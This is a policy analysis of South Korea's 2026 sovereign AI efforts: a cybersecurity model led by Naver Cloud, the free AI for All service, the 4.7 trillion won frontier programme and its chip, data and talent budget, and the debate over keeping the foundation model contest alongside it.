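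### The June ban and the cybersecurity model

Sovereignty had been an argument for Korean models from the start, but the 18-day American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 made the danger of relying on foreign models concrete. On 16 July Bae told a briefing chaired by President Lee Jae Myung that Korea would develop its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that the American restrictions had sped up the effort. By September Bae was arguing that Korea needed a frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to other nations (The Korea Herald, *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model*, 2026).

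The ministry awarded the cybersecurity project to a group of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud, which beat a group led by SK Telecom. Eight months earlier, the ministry had dropped Naver over independence, which was also the main purpose of the cybersecurity model.

The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the support consists of up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips over ten months. The ministry expected to sign the contract in late September, so the work could run until July 2027, well past Bae's deadline. An early version might appear sooner.

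Bae planned to train existing Korean models further on security data, which takes much less computing power than training a new one from scratch. The plan won't produce a Korean equivalent of Mythos, since even Kimi K3, a far larger project, was far behind the best American models at hacking. But a modest model could still check Korean software for common flaws, and a power company could use it without revealing its weak points to a foreign supplier.

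### AI for All

In August the ministry chose groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to run AI for All, a free public service offering chatbots and AI agents to everyone in Korea, with a launch planned by the end of 2026. The groups share 512 B200 chips this year. According to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the proposed budget for 2027 was 250 billion won (about $185 million), enough to rent around 2,000 B200 chips and serve 10 million people a day, about a fifth of the population.

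At least 80% of the models in the service must be Korean, and bidders scored higher for using more of them. 박 (2026) explains in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* that bidders may use foreign models only where no Korean one will do. This is a mild form of the protection Anton Leicht warns against, because anyone disappointed by the free service can keep using ChatGPT, and if many people do, the ministry will get useful feedback on its models.

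Naver, which already offers free AI services, stayed out, reportedly because of the tight schedule and the obligation to use competitors' models. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, worries that government chatbots could take customers from private companies. In *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026), he says the state should instead buy commercial Korean services, so that startups have a first customer they can cite to win others. Having three private groups run AI for All partly does this, though a large company leads each group.

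### The frontier programme

The ministry's most ambitious response to Mythos is a separate frontier programme, which should begin in March 2027. The ministry plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in it. About 3.9 trillion won would go on 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion on training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

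On 2 December the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Tax revenue from the chip boom helped pay for a record increase in spending, so Korea's memory sales are indirectly helping to fund its AI models.

The parties cut the Future Response Fund, which funds the programme, from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion. Most of the cut came from moving 11 schemes, such as marriage and childbirth grants, to other parts of the budget, according to 이데일리's *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관* (2026). The science ministry kept its full 9.4 trillion won for AI.

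After the vote, the ministry gave the amount for chips, data and talent as 4.6 trillion won, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). This is probably not a cut from the September proposal, which had 3.85 trillion for chips, 0.8 trillion for data and 0.025 trillion for talent. Those add up to 4.675 trillion, which officials could have rounded down to 4.6 trillion.

Ryu wanted to invite bids as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients as early as February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). No call for bids was reported in the first few days after the budget vote.

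The state will buy shares instead of giving grants so that the public can share in any profits. Companies will have to add private money. In October the ministry hadn't decided whether to create a special company for the project or allow foreign investors. 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that businesses still couldn't tell what they would gain by taking part.

Bae first considered giving the frontier work to the two winners of the foundation model contest. He told lawmakers he changed his mind because giving particular companies more than 10,000 chips would look like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha still feared that officials would press companies to contribute to a venture with monopoly privileges. He put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors.

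Park also asked who had decided on the programme. Bae said he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the president's office and budget officials, but admitted that some meetings had no minutes. He described the plan as still at the "ideation" stage (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*). This was a weak answer, given that the cabinet had approved the budget proposal five weeks earlier.

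### What $3.5 billion can buy

Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Korea's $3.5 billion is about 0.5% of that. Adding the 11 trillion won of private money Park mentioned would bring Korea's total to nearly $12 billion, or 1.7%. The comparison slightly understates Korea's relative spending on AI, because the American figure includes warehouses and data centres for cloud customers. But Anthropic raised about $100 billion in 2026, so Korea couldn't expect to match even one leading American developer.

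DeepSeek is a more encouraging comparison. It raised a little over 40 billion yuan, or roughly $6 billion, in its first round of outside investment. Ryu calls matching the American companies unrealistic, but thinks public and private money together could produce models close to the best Chinese open ones.

The chips should be enough for a large training run. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 does a little over twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, and a Rubin chip does at least eight times as much. The table shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Korea's AI Basic Act, if the chips ran at 30% of full speed.

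| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s, one foundation model team's share | About 2,300 | 2.3 years |
| 10,000 Rubin chips | About 80,000 | 24 days |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 24 days |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | Nearly 1.2 million | Less than 2 days |

This supports what Ryu told 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, that 1,000 chips per team could never keep up with the frontier. The new cluster could keep up for a single training run, but it would have only about a fifteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Noetra, Japan's industrial AI project, plans to use nearly three times as many Rubin chips as the Korean cluster. The Korean developers would also need the cluster for experiments and, once they had a model, for serving customers.

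The budget is surprisingly high, at about $285,000 per chip. Leicht's estimate for a much larger project was less than $100,000 per chip, including secure data centres. Korea's figure may cover servers, networking and several years of operation. The ministry may also be counting boards rather than individual chips, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin board carries two of them. If so, the cluster would be twice as powerful as the table suggests.

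The data budget would pay for about a trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, and at nearly $600 for that much text, the data must be carefully chosen or specially written. Leading developers train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the Korean teams would have to get most of their data more cheaply.

Hiring may be the programme's biggest constraint. The talent budget of 25 billion won, about $18.5 million, would employ two to four senior researchers for a year at the salaries Leicht expects a rival to American laboratories to pay. Private partners will presumably cover most wages, and many Korean researchers would work in Korea for less. But the programme needs people who have trained very large models, and laboratories around the world compete for them.

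Even if the program succeeds, South Korea will have spent billions on a model close to those that Moonshot and DeepSeek release for free. The investment makes sense only if the country values things it can't get by downloading those models, such as engineers who can build the next version and a model its army is willing to trust. A domestic model would also give South Korea some protection if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best models.

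### Can a model trained on Nvidia chips be sovereign?

A finished Korean model would be sovereign in the sense that nobody abroad could withdraw it. But later Korean models, like future models from Mistral and Noetra, would depend on further shipments of American chips.

The ministry's objection to Naver's use of a Chinese component looks strange. Naver had already downloaded the component and nobody could take it back, whereas every team in the contest depended on American chips that Washington could stop supplying. The best defence of the rule is that Korea wants engineers who can build every part of a model themselves. That is a sensible aim, but the rule does little to protect the supply of hardware.

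Korean chip designers could partly reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia. Upstage is working with one such company, FuriosaAI, and KT's group for AI for All includes another, Rebellions. The 2027 budget also contains money to develop and test new AI chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so Korean chips could first be used to run models for public services, leaving Nvidia processors for training. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to argue against cutting Korea off, because it needs Korean memory, but SK hynix's failure to get licences for its Dalian factory suggests that such pressure may achieve little.

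### One programme or two?

The foundation model contest is in its third round, and the ministry expects to choose the two winners in February. Several experts doubt that the contest should continue alongside the frontier programme. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies will want the frontier model once it exists, so the state should concentrate its resources on that model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to consider upgrading existing models and to avoid paying twice for the same data (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). He also asks for a clear goal and timetable, because the frontier will be different next year.

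Bae replies that many industries don't need a huge model. A factory may prefer one that is cheaper, faster, more secure and trained for its own work. He wants the foundation models to serve companies and public bodies, and the frontier model to deal with cyberattacks and problems that AI couldn't previously solve. Ending the contest early would also break promises to companies that have spent a year and a half on it.

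Bae is right about what factories need, but a successful frontier model could also meet that need, because developers can distil a large model into smaller ones. However, nobody will have that frontier model for some time, and it may fail, while the three remaining teams already have models that companies can use.

Continuing the contest would also take little computing power. The two winners would get 1,000 B200s each, about 6% of the computing power of the 10,000 Rubin chips. Splitting the country's best engineers between the programmes would be a bigger problem, but the ministry can limit it by letting the winners choose between joining the frontier effort and specialising in industrial models, as Ryu has suggested.

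If the call for frontier bids opens this month, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage will have to prepare applications while still competing in the third round, before they know how much winning that round will count.
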